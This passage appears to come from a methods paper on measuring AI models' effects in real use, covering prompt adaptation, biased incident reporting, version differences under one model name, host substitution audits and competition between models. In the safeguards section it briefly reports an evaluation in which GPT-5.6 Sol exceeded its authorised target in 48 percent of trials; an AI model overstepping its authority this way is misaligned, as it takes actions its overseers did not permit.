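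An overlap check on request length would not reveal the problem, even if L had received none of the hardest tasks, because both models have plenty of long and short requests. Comparing H and L within the same programmer's work removes differences in skill between programmers, but a programmer may still save the worst bugs for H. A better approach is to have someone rate each task's difficulty before anyone chooses a model for it.

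### Changes in behaviour that the model causes

The rating has to come first because a model can change what its users do. Researchers should adjust for skill and budget, which exist before the choice, but not for changes the choice causes. If H's users write longer requests because H makes good use of the detail, adjusting for length removes part of H's effect.

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much such changes matter. They gave 1,893 people a target picture and at least ten attempts to reproduce it by writing prompts for an image generator. They randomly assigned each person one of three systems: DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 automatically rewriting the prompts. People whose best image was in the top 20 percent earned an $8 bonus. They scored every image by its similarity to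 the target, using a neural network called CLIP.

People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people with DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24 percent longer. To separate the model from the prompts, the researchers later ran both groups' prompts on both models. Let $Q(m, x)$ be the average score of model $m$ with prompts $x$, where $x_2$ are the prompts people wrote for DALL-E 2 and $x_3$ those they wrote for DALL-E 3. Then

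$$Q(3, x_3) - Q(2, x_2) = \big[Q(3, x_2) - Q(2, x_2)\big] + \big[Q(3, x_3) - Q(3, x_2)\big].$$

Running the old prompts on the new model raised the score by 0.0084, about 51 percent of the gain. The prompts people adapted added another 0.0079, about 48 percent (the shares do not sum to 100 because of rounding).

On DALL-E 2, the new prompts scored only 0.0020 higher than the old ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. If we credit the prompts with that 0.0020 and the model with the rest, the model accounts for about 88 percent of the gain. Both calculations are valid, because most of the benefit came from using a better model with prompts written for it. People could not have achieved half the gain by writing better prompts for DALL-E 2.

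A benchmark score may therefore miss part of a model's advantage in use. Many benchmarks send the same prompts to every model, so a score gap is closer to the 0.0084 than to the 0.0164. The experiment covered only one pair of image models and a session of up to 25 minutes, so the share could be very different for programming over several months. The product can also interfere with adaptation. Automatic prompt rewriting, the default for developers using DALL-E 3, removed 58 percent of the new model's advantage, often by adding details that people had not asked for.

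Jahani and colleagues assigned the models at random, so the longer prompts must have been a response to DALL-E 3. After an ordinary release, longer prompts might instead mean that careful writers chose the new model. Following the same people as they switch models helps, but their behaviour just after the switch may not last. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* describes two opposing influences on people who switch: habits formed with the old model and a wish to explore.

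A better model may also change which tasks people attempt. Some developers in METR's study said they took on different types of task when they had AI agents. Suppose a programmer using L attempts 80 easy and 20 hard tasks and completes 82 of them, at the rates in the table. With H, she attempts 50 more hard tasks, which she would not have tried before, and completes 118 of the 150. Her completion rate falls from 82 to 79 percent, although she finishes 36 more tasks. Reweighting to a common mix would correctly show that H is better on any given task, but would miss the value of the extra work. To capture that value, a study needs to count completed tasks per person, weighted by how much each is worth.

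### Who reports incidents

Counts of reported harms depend on who uses a model and on who reports. For model $m$, let $n_m$ be the number of uses, $h_m$ the chance that a use causes harm, and $r_m$ the chance that someone reports a harm when it happens. The expected number of reports is

$$R_m = n_m \, h_m \, r_m.$$

Suppose people use H and L a million times each. H causes harm in 2 of every 10,000 uses, and its users report half of the cases, which makes 100 reports. L causes harm in 4 of every 10,000 uses, but its users report only a tenth of the cases, which makes 40. H looks two and a half times as dangerous as L by the count of reports, although it caused half as much harm.

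Differences in reporting of this size are plausible because a security engineer is likely to notice that a model has exposed a password and to know where to report it, while a novice may not notice. Dividing reports by usage corrects for $n_m$ but not for $r_m$. Even $h_m$ depends partly on the users, because people who trust H may let it run commands on live systems but use L only for drafts.

The recorded outcome of a pull request can depend heavily on the person or tool that records it. *Merged, Not Measured* finds that reviewers other than the submitter approved 35 percent of agents' pull requests and 53 percent of humans' in the same projects. Projects merged about 95 percent of the approved pull requests from each group, so the difference arose at approval, and the study could not determine what reviewers based that decision on. In one project, crewAI, a researcher who counted comments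 as a sign of human scrutiny would mostly be counting a tool's output, because 220 of the 283 agent pull requests carried an automatic review comment posted from a maintainer's account, and for 162 of them it was the only comment from a third party.

To compare harms more fairly, researchers could randomly sample uses of H and L within the same kinds of task and have the same reviewers check both samples without knowing which model was involved. If only public reports exist, researchers can at least calculate how large a difference in reporting would reverse the ranking. In the example, any difference above a factor of 2.5 would reverse it.

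### Tribbia's within-version estimator

Most of these problems come from comparing people who chose different models. When a company updates its model for everyone at once, users don't choose, but there is also no control group. Tribbia (2026), who works at Google, proposes a method for this case in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*. The method starts from the fact that an update rarely improves everything equally. If it improves coding more than creative writing, programmers get a bigger improvement than novelists.

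The method first measures $w_{ic}$, the share of user $i$'s activity in task category $c$ during the seven weeks before the model update. These shares stay fixed for the rest of the study because weekly updates would mix in people's reactions to the new version, such as a move towards the tasks it does well.

Next, raters score the quality $q_{c,v}$ of each version $v$ in each category, and every user gets a weighted average of the scores:

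$$Q_{it} = \sum_c w_{ic} \, q_{c,v(t)},$$

where $v(t)$ is the version in use in week $t$. Tribbia then centres this within each version by subtracting the average over all users, $Q^c_{it} = Q_{it} - \bar Q_{v(t)}$. What remains is how much better or worse the version is for this user's work than for the average user's.

Finally, he regresses weekly active days on $Q^c_{it}$, with a separate term for each version and controls for the week, subscription type and earlier activity. The version terms absorb anything that affects all users equally, such as press coverage of the launch.

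The recorded shares are only a rough measure of what people really use the model for, and such noise usually pulls the estimate towards zero. Tribbia corrects for it by dividing the estimate by a reliability of 0.861, the average correlation between users' shares before and after the updates. He tested the method on synthetic data, with 100,000 simulated users over 26 weeks and a true effect that he had set to 1. The estimate before correction was 0.876, and

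$$\frac{0.876}{0.861} = 1.017,$$

with a 95 percent interval from 0.915 to 1.109. A regression without version terms recovered only 63 percent of the true effect, and one with shares updated every week recovered 62 percent.

The same correction made the estimate worse for another outcome, session length. The true effect was 0.400, and the correction moved the estimate from 0.396 to 0.459, with an interval that excluded the true value. Tribbia warns against applying the correction to every outcome in the same way. He could see the error because he had chosen the true effect himself, whereas a company with real data would not know the true effect.

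Synthetic data also can't show whether the method's main assumption, that users' task shares are unrelated to how their activity would have changed anyway, holds for real people. In Tribbia's example, the assumption could fail because software engineers and creative writers may follow different trends.

An example with two users and two categories shows how large this bias could be. In the simulated data, an update path raises coding quality from 3.50 to 4.41 and writing quality from 2.79 to 3.77. After the update, an engineer who spends 80 percent of her time on coding and 20 percent on writing gets an average quality of 4.28. A writer with the opposite shares gets 3.90, which is 0.38 lower. Suppose quality has no effect on activity and both users were active four days a week before the update. When the update arrives, the engineer's employer also starts telling staff to use AI more, so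 she rises to 4.5 days while the writer stays at four. Comparing the two afterwards gives an apparent effect of $0.5 / 0.38$, or about 1.3 extra days per point of quality, when the true effect is zero. The version terms don't remove this bias, because the employer's instruction affected only engineers. Controlling for earlier activity doesn't remove it either, because both users started at four days.

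In the example, the engineer's quality was already 0.43 higher than the writer's before the update, so little of the comparison comes from the update itself. The method relies mainly on differences between people with different kinds of work. Lasting differences in how often these people use AI will therefore also bias the comparison unless the controls capture them.

Tribbia's checks would probably not detect the engineers' trend. In one, he shuffled the quality scores among users of the same version and found no effect, as expected. But shuffling also separates the engineers from their scores, so the result would be the same even if their trend had biased the main estimate. In another, he replaced current quality with the next version's quality, which should have no effect yet. The two had a correlation of 0.97 in his data, so the check could not separate their effects. A company with real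 records could compare engineers' and writers' activity in the weeks before the update. That would reveal a trend already under way, but not an instruction from employers that arrived in the same week as the new version.

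## Is the model that was tested the model that people used?

A company can use Tribbia's method only if it knows which version of its model was running each week. Outside researchers usually have only a name, such as "Claude Sonnet 4", that appears both in their usage records and on a leaderboard. That name may cover several systems that perform differently, and the one that earned the benchmark score may have served only some users, or none.

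### What a comparison by name estimates

*Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) works out what a study estimates when a treatment comes in several versions. One of its examples is a hospital with three surgeons. If the surgeons differ in skill, "the result this patient would have with surgery" has no single value until someone specifies who operates.

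Let $Y_i(H, v)$ be the result of use $i$ with version $v$ of model H. The condition that all versions give the same result may hold for one outcome and fail for another, since two versions may solve the same tasks at very different costs.

When it fails, a comparison by name still has a meaning. Let $V_i(H)$ be the version that use $i$ would get if H served it. The comparison estimates

$$E[Y_i(H, V_i(H))] - E[Y_i(L, V_i(L))],$$

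which is the average result if everyone used H, each in the version they would have got, minus the same average for L. If all the versions of H get similar work, the first term is an average of their success rates, weighted by each version's share of use. Researchers can estimate it without knowing who had which version.

However, researchers have to adjust for anything that affects both which model people use and which version they get, even if it has no other effect on results. VanderWeele and Hernan give the example of a health plan that influences both whether a patient has surgery and who performs it. For AI models, an employer's cloud contract could do the same. Suppose one cloud company runs H at full quality and a second runs a compressed copy, so that people using H complete 80 percent of their tasks on the first cloud and 70 percent on the second. People using L complete 75 percent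 on both. If half of all users are on each cloud, moving everyone from L to H would not change the average completion rate. But if 80 percent of H's present users are on the first cloud, H's observed rate is 78 percent, and it appears 3 points better than L. Comparing H with L within each cloud and averaging the two gaps, +5 and −5, gives the correct answer of zero.

### An open-weight model with three kinds of version

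Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that completes 80 percent of a set of tasks, while a rival model completes 75 percent. Most people don't run the official weights. Some run copies compressed to fit cheaper hardware, and others run versions fine-tuned on more data.

| Version | Share of use | Success rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official weights | 25% | 80% | 20.0 points |
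| Compressed copies | 45% | 74% | 33.3 points |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 30% | 65% | 19.5 points |
| Everything under the name | 100% | 72.8% | 72.8 points |

The tested version is 5 points ahead of the rival, but the average across all versions sharing the model's name is 2.2 points behind. Compressed copies lower the average by $0.45 \times 6 = 2.7$ points, and fine-tuned derivatives lower it by another $0.30 \times 15 = 4.5$. A researcher who had only the name would conclude that the benchmark ranked the two models in the wrong order, even though the ranking was correct for the version tested.

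The average also changes when the versions' shares of use change. If the official weights rose to 45 percent of use and the fine-tuned derivatives fell to 10 percent, the average would be 75.8 percent and the model would overtake its rival, even though no version had improved.

This assumes that each version gets the same kind of work. Suppose instead that the fine-tuned derivatives write hospital letters, and that the official weights would have succeeded on only 55 percent of those. In that case, fine-tuning raised the model's overall average from 69.8 to 72.8 percent, even though the table makes fine-tuning look like the main reason for the shortfall.

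### Where versions diverge

| Source of difference | What can differ under one name |
|---|---|
| Test-only variants | The developer enters a specially tuned version on a leaderboard and releases another |
| Test software | The software that runs the benchmark gives the model more or less help than customers' software does |
| Silent updates | The developer changes the weights or settings and keeps the name |
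| System prompts | A product adds its own hidden instructions to each request |
| Routing and fallback | Some requests go to another model or to the wrong server |
| Safeguards | A filter blocks requests that the bare model would have answered |
| Compression | A host stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save money |
| Hosting provider | Hosts differ in software, hardware and limits on length |
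| Derivatives | Someone fine-tunes or merges the weights, and users still call the result by the original name |

The top two rows concern how the model got its score, and the rest mostly concern what users receive.

### The Llama 4 variant on LMArena

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), a site where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But Meta had entered an "experimental" version that differed from the one it released for download. LMArena described this version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made that clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the match-ups. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models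 show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers in these were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

LMArena then added the version that people could download. It placed below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The site and the voting method were the same both times, so the drop must be due mainly to the change of version. A researcher who compared the second-place ranking with results from companies running the downloaded weights would have thought a top-ranked model was doing badly, and might have blamed the leaderboard. That would have been partly fair, since the variant's high ranking suggests that voters reward a chatty style, which may not help anyone finish a task. But those companies never had the variant, so their weak results would not have been evidence about its score.

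### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The same weights can get different scores, because a score also depends on the harness, the software that runs a model through a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, at a cost of about $26,000, with the Standard harness, which carries forward whatever notes the model saves. It scored 99.9 percent, for about $19,000, with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can build on its earlier work.

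OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported the effect of these two settings on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

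TNW also reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, as TNW's own launch coverage did, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra leads by 92.1 points in that comparison, but 37.2 of those points come from changing its harness, and its lead is 54.9 points when both models use the Standard harness. Using the mismatched scores would also distort the validation equation. If Astra raised some deployed outcome by 5.5 points over Sol, the gain per benchmark point would be 0.10 with the Standard scores but 0.06 with the mismatched ones, which would make the benchmark look considerably less useful than it is.

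Neither of Astra's scores is the true one, so a researcher comparing scores with results in use should choose the harness closest to the users' software. Customers who call Astra through OpenAI's own interface with both settings on have something like the adapter. Those who wrote their own software around the model may be closer to the Standard harness. If a study includes both groups, no single score describes what they all used.

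### Hosts that change the weights

A company that runs an open model for users may alter it to save money. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test for such changes and applied it to 31 endpoints, the addresses to which software sends requests. Nine companies ran these endpoints in summer 2024 and claimed that each one served one of four Llama models.

For each test, the researchers collected an average of ten answers to each of 20 or 25 prompts from the endpoint, and as many from the weights that Meta had published. They measured the similarity $k$ of two answers by counting the positions at which both had the same character. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

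$$\text{MMD} = E[k(p, p')] + E[k(q, q')] - 2E[k(p, q)],$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are answers from Meta's weights and $q$ and $q'$ are the endpoint's answers to the same prompt. If the endpoint runs the same model, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from one source do, and the statistic is close to zero. In simulations with that number of answers, the test caught compressed or watermarked models about 77 percent of the time.

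The researchers accepted two common levels of numerical precision and failed an endpoint only if it differed from both. Eleven of the 31 failed. At the 1 percent significance level they used, chance would explain fewer than one. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from a different company. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that the company saw no results before publication.)

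An endpoint can fail the test without giving worse answers. On a set of programming problems, the test statistic accounted for about 39 percent of the variation in the accuracy gap between versions, and in some cases the two versions gave very different answers but both got almost everything wrong. The endpoints are also two years old. Still, the result weakens any study that treats an open model as the same product at every host, including Demirer and colleagues' estimate of how buyers respond to price.

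### Resellers that substitute another model

Researchers can check a hosted open model against its published weights, but nobody outside the developer has a closed model's weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses "model substitution" to mean covertly serving a different model from the one advertised, and warns that this invalidates benchmarks run through third-party services.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that resell access to closed models in regions where the developer doesn't offer it, without saying where the answers come from. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They audited 24 endpoints at three of the services using a "fingerprinting" method, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen prompts. Eleven endpoints failed, and another three deviated substantially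 from the official model.

Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82 percent of the questions in MedQA, a medical test, through Google's official service, but only about 37 percent through the three shadow services. Measured harmfulness ranged from about 0.23 points below the official figure to nearly twice the official figure, so a safety researcher using these services could have underestimated or overestimated the model's harmfulness.

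Zhang and colleagues chose the three services partly because they were popular, and do not claim that the other 14 fail at the same rate. They also note that a fingerprint is only probabilistic evidence of which model was running. Their definition excludes services that disclose their routing, such as OpenRouter, so the audit gives no reason to distrust OpenRouter's records.

A hidden change to a model may barely affect the usual measures of quality. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, built five methods that a dishonest provider could use to raise bills by making a model write more, since customers pay by the token. Each made answers more than ten times longer on average, while accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points. Their audit of 15 real services flagged seven for behaviour consistent with such manipulation. A study of cost would need to account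 for these changes, even if a study of task success could reasonably ignore them.

Substitution is harder to detect when it affects only some requests. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, describe the answers from such a service as a mixture,

$$P_{\text{service}} = (1 - \pi)\,P_H + \pi\,P_S,$$

where $P_H$ and $P_S$ are the distributions of answers from the advertised model and the substitute, and $\pi$ is the chance that a request goes to the substitute. Success rates mix in the same way if the two models get similar requests. If H completes 80 percent of tasks, S completes 60 percent and $\pi$ is 0.25, customers complete 75 percent with what they believe is H. A rival at 76 percent would then look better than H, although H itself is 4 points ahead.

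Miao and colleagues test for substitution by repeatedly asking an endpoint to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents on the models they priced. But a service that recognises the audit can send those requests to the real model and still give everyone else a substitute. A different system prompt or other setting can also make an endpoint fail the audit even when it serves the advertised model.

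### Serving faults at Anthropic

A model can also change when its developer is trying to keep it the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, 0.8 percent at first, went to servers meant for much longer texts. A routine change to the way Anthropic spread its traffic increased the share on 29 August, and it peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third came from a bug in the software that compiles the model for Google's chips.

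Suppose that misdirected requests succeeded 20 percentage points less often than others. Sonnet 4's overall success rate would then have been 0.16 points lower at the beginning and 3.2 points lower in the worst hour. A study that used Sonnet 4 as its control group in that hour would have overestimated the effect of the model it was evaluating by 3.2 points. The error would also have depended on where people bought access, because misdirected requests peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

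The damage was also uneven among users. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a much worse model than others for a whole session. Anyone who treated each message as an independent observation would have overstated the precision of the results.

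Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Rerunning a benchmark during a study is therefore a weak check on whether the model has changed.

### Safeguards and fallback models

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a score for one should apply to the other on most work. But Fable 5.1's safeguards block some requests, including some in computer security. For those requests, a Mythos 5.1 score measures an ability that Fable 5.1's users cannot use.

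The measured difference between models also depends on what happens to blocked requests. After the suspension, for example, Fable 5's safety classifier sent them to Opus 4.8. Suppose Fable 5 would complete 80 percent of security tasks without the classifier, Opus 4.8 completes 60 percent, and the classifier blocks half the tasks. Fable 5's users then complete 70 percent, so its lead over Opus 4.8 is 10 points instead of 20. In a comparison of these two models, such as Hua's, the blocked requests add nothing to the measured difference because Opus 4.8 answers them in both groups.

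Tests of harm have a similar problem. OpenAI reports an evaluation of whether a model oversteps its authority to finish a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, but Sol was running without its production safeguards. If Sol's customers report few such incidents, the evaluation may still have been accurate, because the safeguards may have stopped most of them.

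### Whose results are a derivative's?

When people fine-tune an open model, a researcher has to decide whether to count the results as effects of the original model. In the open-weight example, that decision determines whether the estimated effect is positive or negative.

| Treatment of derivatives | Difference from the rival | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Assign their results to the base model | −2.2 points | The effect of moving everyone to the model, in whatever version they would get |
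| Treat them as new models | +5 for the official weights, −1 for compressed copies, −10 for fine-tuned derivatives | The effect of each version separately |
| Keep only verified copies of the tested version | +5 points | The effect of the version with the benchmark score, which has a quarter of the use |

Attributing the effects of every version to the base model makes sense for someone who can't control which version people get. VanderWeele and Hernan make the same point about a patient who must decide whether to have surgery but can't choose the surgeon, so the relevant figure is the average over surgeons. The approach also makes sense for deciding whether a developer should release weights at all. If someone fine-tunes away a model's refusals and uses the result for fraud, that harm is an effect of the release, but it isn't evidence that the safety tests on the original weights were wrong.

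To validate a benchmark, it is better to treat each derivative as a new model. This requires running the benchmark on every derivative, because the original's score was measured on a different model. Many derivatives will have too few users for a useful estimate. Derivatives of the same base also share many of its strengths and weaknesses, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence about the slope $\theta$ than a hundred unrelated models would.

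Small changes to a model can have wide effects, so treating a lightly modified copy as the base model can be a mistake. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples. After one pass through the data, which took 42 training steps, their test distinguished the result from the original more than half the time. Fine-tuning on computer code even changed how the model continued passages from Wikipedia. A researcher therefore can't assume that a derivative made for programming still behaves like the original on other tasks.

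Restricting the study to verified copies gives the cleanest comparison with the score. For downloaded weights, a checksum can confirm that a file is identical to the official one. But people who run large models uncompressed have expensive hardware and probably the staff to manage it, so a 5-point lead among them might not hold for everyone else.

VanderWeele and Hernan also consider assigning versions in chosen proportions. If a company ran the official weights for 80 percent of its work and a compressed copy for the rest, it would expect a success rate of $0.8 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 74 = 78.8$ percent, 3.8 points above the rival. This estimate is more useful to the company than any row of the table if its tasks resemble those in the study.

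Every estimate except the name-level one requires a record of which version was used each time. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

### Version identifiers and fixed snapshots

Developers can help by giving each version its own identifier and keeping it available as a fixed snapshot, which should always refer to the same weights. An alias such as "latest" may point to different weights from one month to the next. Practitioners interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) name models that change during a trial as a problem and propose guaranteed snapshots as one remedy.

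A snapshot fixes the weights but not necessarily the rest of the system. In August 2025, some requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, even though the model name was still correct. A study therefore also needs to record the host, system prompt, reasoning setting and any fallback to another model, both for the model people used and for the benchmark run. If the records show that a version changed partway through, the researcher can analyse the periods before and after as two treatments.

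Studying only people who use snapshots also has a drawback, because they may not be typical users. They are likely to be engineers who maintain established software and want to avoid unexpected changes, while most users of a chat product get whatever version the company is running that day.

When no identifier is available, researchers can audit the endpoint. Gao and colleagues' test can compare an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones, so it also works for closed models. Audits as cheap as Miao and colleagues' could be run every week of a study. An endpoint that fails has changed in some way, but the researcher still has to find out whether the change affects the outcome.

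Passing an audit also doesn't prove that two versions perform equally well. To show that, a researcher has to decide how large a difference would matter, then measure the outcome precisely enough to rule out a difference that large. If both versions complete about 80 percent of tasks, estimating the difference to within 1 percentage point with 95 percent confidence takes roughly 12,300 tasks on each version.

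## How do competing models change each other's results?

L's average results may change when H comes out, even if audits confirm that L's weights, host and settings stayed the same throughout a study. Some of L's users leave, its developer may cut the price, and the users who stay may edit code that colleagues wrote with H. This interference is a problem for any study that uses L to show what would have happened without H, because H's release has affected L too. The problem is usually worst when L is a close substitute for H, such as H's predecessor.

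### Users who leave the older model

Suppose 1,000 people use L. Of these, 600 bring easy tasks and complete 90 percent of them, and 400 bring hard tasks and complete 50 percent. L's average is

$$\frac{600 \times 90 + 400 \times 50}{1000} = 74 \text{ percent}.$$

Then H comes out and 300 of the hard-task users move to it. Among the 700 who stay, the average is

$$\frac{600 \times 90 + 100 \times 50}{700} = 84.3 \text{ percent}.$$

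L has not changed, and nobody who still uses it is getting better results. It just has less of the hard work.

Suppose the 300 people who moved complete 60 percent of their tasks with H, a gain of 10 points. A researcher who knows only L's average before and after the release will subtract its rise from their gain and get $10 - 10.3 = -0.3$, which makes H look useless. She should have subtracted zero, because L's average would have stayed at 74 percent without H. Her difference-in-differences estimate is therefore 10.3 points too low, and the error would be the same size whatever H's true effect was.

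The researcher can avoid this by following the same people. The 700 who stayed were already completing 84.3 percent of their tasks before the release, so their change is zero and the estimate is 10. But this doesn't work if people move only some of their tasks. A programmer might give L 60 easy and 40 hard tasks a month, then send 30 of the hard ones to H. Her completion rate with L would rise from 74 to 84.3 percent. The researcher then has to count all of the programmer's tasks, whichever model did them, as Hua did with pull requests.

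In general, let $p_{gt}$ be the share of L's tasks that are of kind $g$ in period $t$, and $y_{gt}$ the success rate on them. The change in L's average is

$$\bar Y_{L2} - \bar Y_{L1} = \sum_g (p_{g2} - p_{g1})\,y_{g1} + \sum_g p_{g2}\,(y_{g2} - y_{g1}).$$

The sum with $p_{g2} - p_{g1}$ comes from the changed mix of work, and the sum with $y_{g2} - y_{g1}$ comes from different results on the same kind of work. In the example, the sums are 10.3 and 0. When a release changes how well people do with L, the second sum is no longer zero, and following the same people doesn't remove it.

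### Fradkin's case studies

How much usage an older model loses to a new one depends on where the new model's users come from. Fradkin studied this with daily token counts from OpenRouter for 11 January to 11 April 2025. He dropped models created before 2024 and merged test versions with final ones, leaving 16,584 daily observations of 249 models. He also compiled weekly figures for the largest apps that disclose their usage. For each of three releases, he plotted the new model's usage and that of its likely competitors.

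| Release in 2025 | Models compared | What happened to them | Fradkin's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 5 February | Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek, two Llama models | None fell as the new model rose | The release greatly expanded the market |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, with no obvious movement in the others | People switched within the Claude Sonnet family |
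| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek, GPT-4o | No obvious change | The release expanded the market, though the long-run effect was still unclear |

In all three cases, usage of the new model jumped and then stabilised within a few weeks, although usage of Gemini 2.5 Pro continued to grow at a slower pace. Fradkin suggests two reasons why Claude users mostly switched to another Claude model. People willing to pay for the best coding model may already have been using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found the move easy, or some users may be loyal to the brand.

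He states two assumptions behind these interpretations. The first is that no other event around the release, such as a large app starting to use OpenRouter, affected demand to a similar degree. The second is that the release itself did not cause people to start or stop using OpenRouter. He says both need to be checked for each release.

The assumption that people joining OpenRouter bring new demand is hard to accept for the Gemini models. If a programmer who had been buying from Google directly joined OpenRouter to try Gemini 2.0 Flash, her tokens would look like new demand even though she had only changed where she bought them. Someone who switched from ChatGPT to Gemini 2.0 Flash on OpenRouter would also look like new demand, since OpenRouter does not record ChatGPT use.

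Growth can also hide substitution. OpenRouter's traffic rose from around 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion during the study. If a rival model's traffic would have grown from 100 to 130 without the release but stayed at 100 because of it, the release reduced that traffic by 30, yet the plot shows a flat line. The fall in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's usage is better evidence that substitution occurred than the flat lines are that it didn't, because the fall happened while the platform was growing.

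### Later evidence on substitution

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, whose paper supersedes Fradkin's earlier one, studied six releases on OpenRouter. They compared each new model with the five most popular models at the time, over the 20 days before and after its release. Usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as usage of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. Claude 4 Sonnet then displaced 3.7 in much the same way, although demand for 3.7 remained substantial.

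One study found little visible substitution after the releases of Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash. Nothing changed abruptly when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out either, but usage of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model flattened as Gemini's grew. This pattern is consistent with Gemini drawing usage that would otherwise have gone to those two models, while growth in the overall market kept their usage from falling.

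xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 took a huge share of the market within a week of its release in late August 2025, helped by partnerships with coding apps and subsidised prices. In the coding app Roo Code it was free. The other leading models' usage stayed on trend, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that the release enlarged the market. It was also the only one of the major releases they marked that came with an unusual jump in OpenRouter's total traffic. That makes the case for market expansion stronger for Grok than for the Gemini models.

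Taboga estimates that the leading US developers' closed models lost most of their share of OpenRouter's tokens while their token volume kept growing, so a falling market share is not evidence that users have left.

Demirer and colleagues could observe individual companies on Microsoft's Azure service. The share of customers using each of the two most popular existing models had been fairly flat, but it dropped steeply as soon as OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Substitution can therefore be strong outside the Claude family too.

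These findings make it harder to choose a comparison model. A predecessor from the same developer often has the same licence and a similar price, which removes two confounders, but it may also lose the most users to H. A rival's model may keep its users but differ in licence and price. The predecessor is probably the better choice if the researcher can follow individual users and all their tasks. If she has only averages by model name, she also needs to know which tasks moved, which token counts do not show. For example, L's average would have stayed at 74 percent if a random tenth of its users had left.

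### Price cuts and rival releases

Developers may respond to a competitor by improving what they offer. The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* reports that OpenAI cut the prices of two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent, and that Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. *中国AI涨价美国降价* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that on 21 August OpenAI announced a further cut, lowering the price of GPT-5.6 Sol for three months from $5 to $4 per million input tokens and from $30 to $20 per million output tokens.

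These cuts came after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, but the companies gave reasons other than competition. OpenAI said that more efficient models had lowered its costs, and Anthropic said it wanted customers to have predictable costs. Even if competition caused the cuts, K3 was only part of that competition. The Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026) counts five major Chinese releases in eight weeks.

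Suppose L's developer cuts its price because of H, and L's users spend the savings on retrying failed tasks, which raises their completion rate by 3 points. A researcher who uses them as a comparison group will estimate a gain from H that is 3 points smaller. That estimate is right if she wants to know how H compares with L at its new price, but it leaves out the benefit that L's users got from the price cut H caused.

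Rivals may also bring forward their releases. The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026) reports that Alibaba previewed its Qwen3.8 model on 19 July, three days after K3's release. A day later, Tencent extended a free trial of its Hy3 model to 5 August. The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out* reports that Alibaba's preview was heavily discounted. Anthropic and Google also released models within days.

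Alibaba could not have trained a model with 2.4 trillion parameters in three days, so K3 can have affected only the timing or price of the preview. Either way, people who did not adopt K3 are a poor comparison group for estimating what would have happened without it, because many of them may have been trying another new model by the end of July.

### Limited capacity

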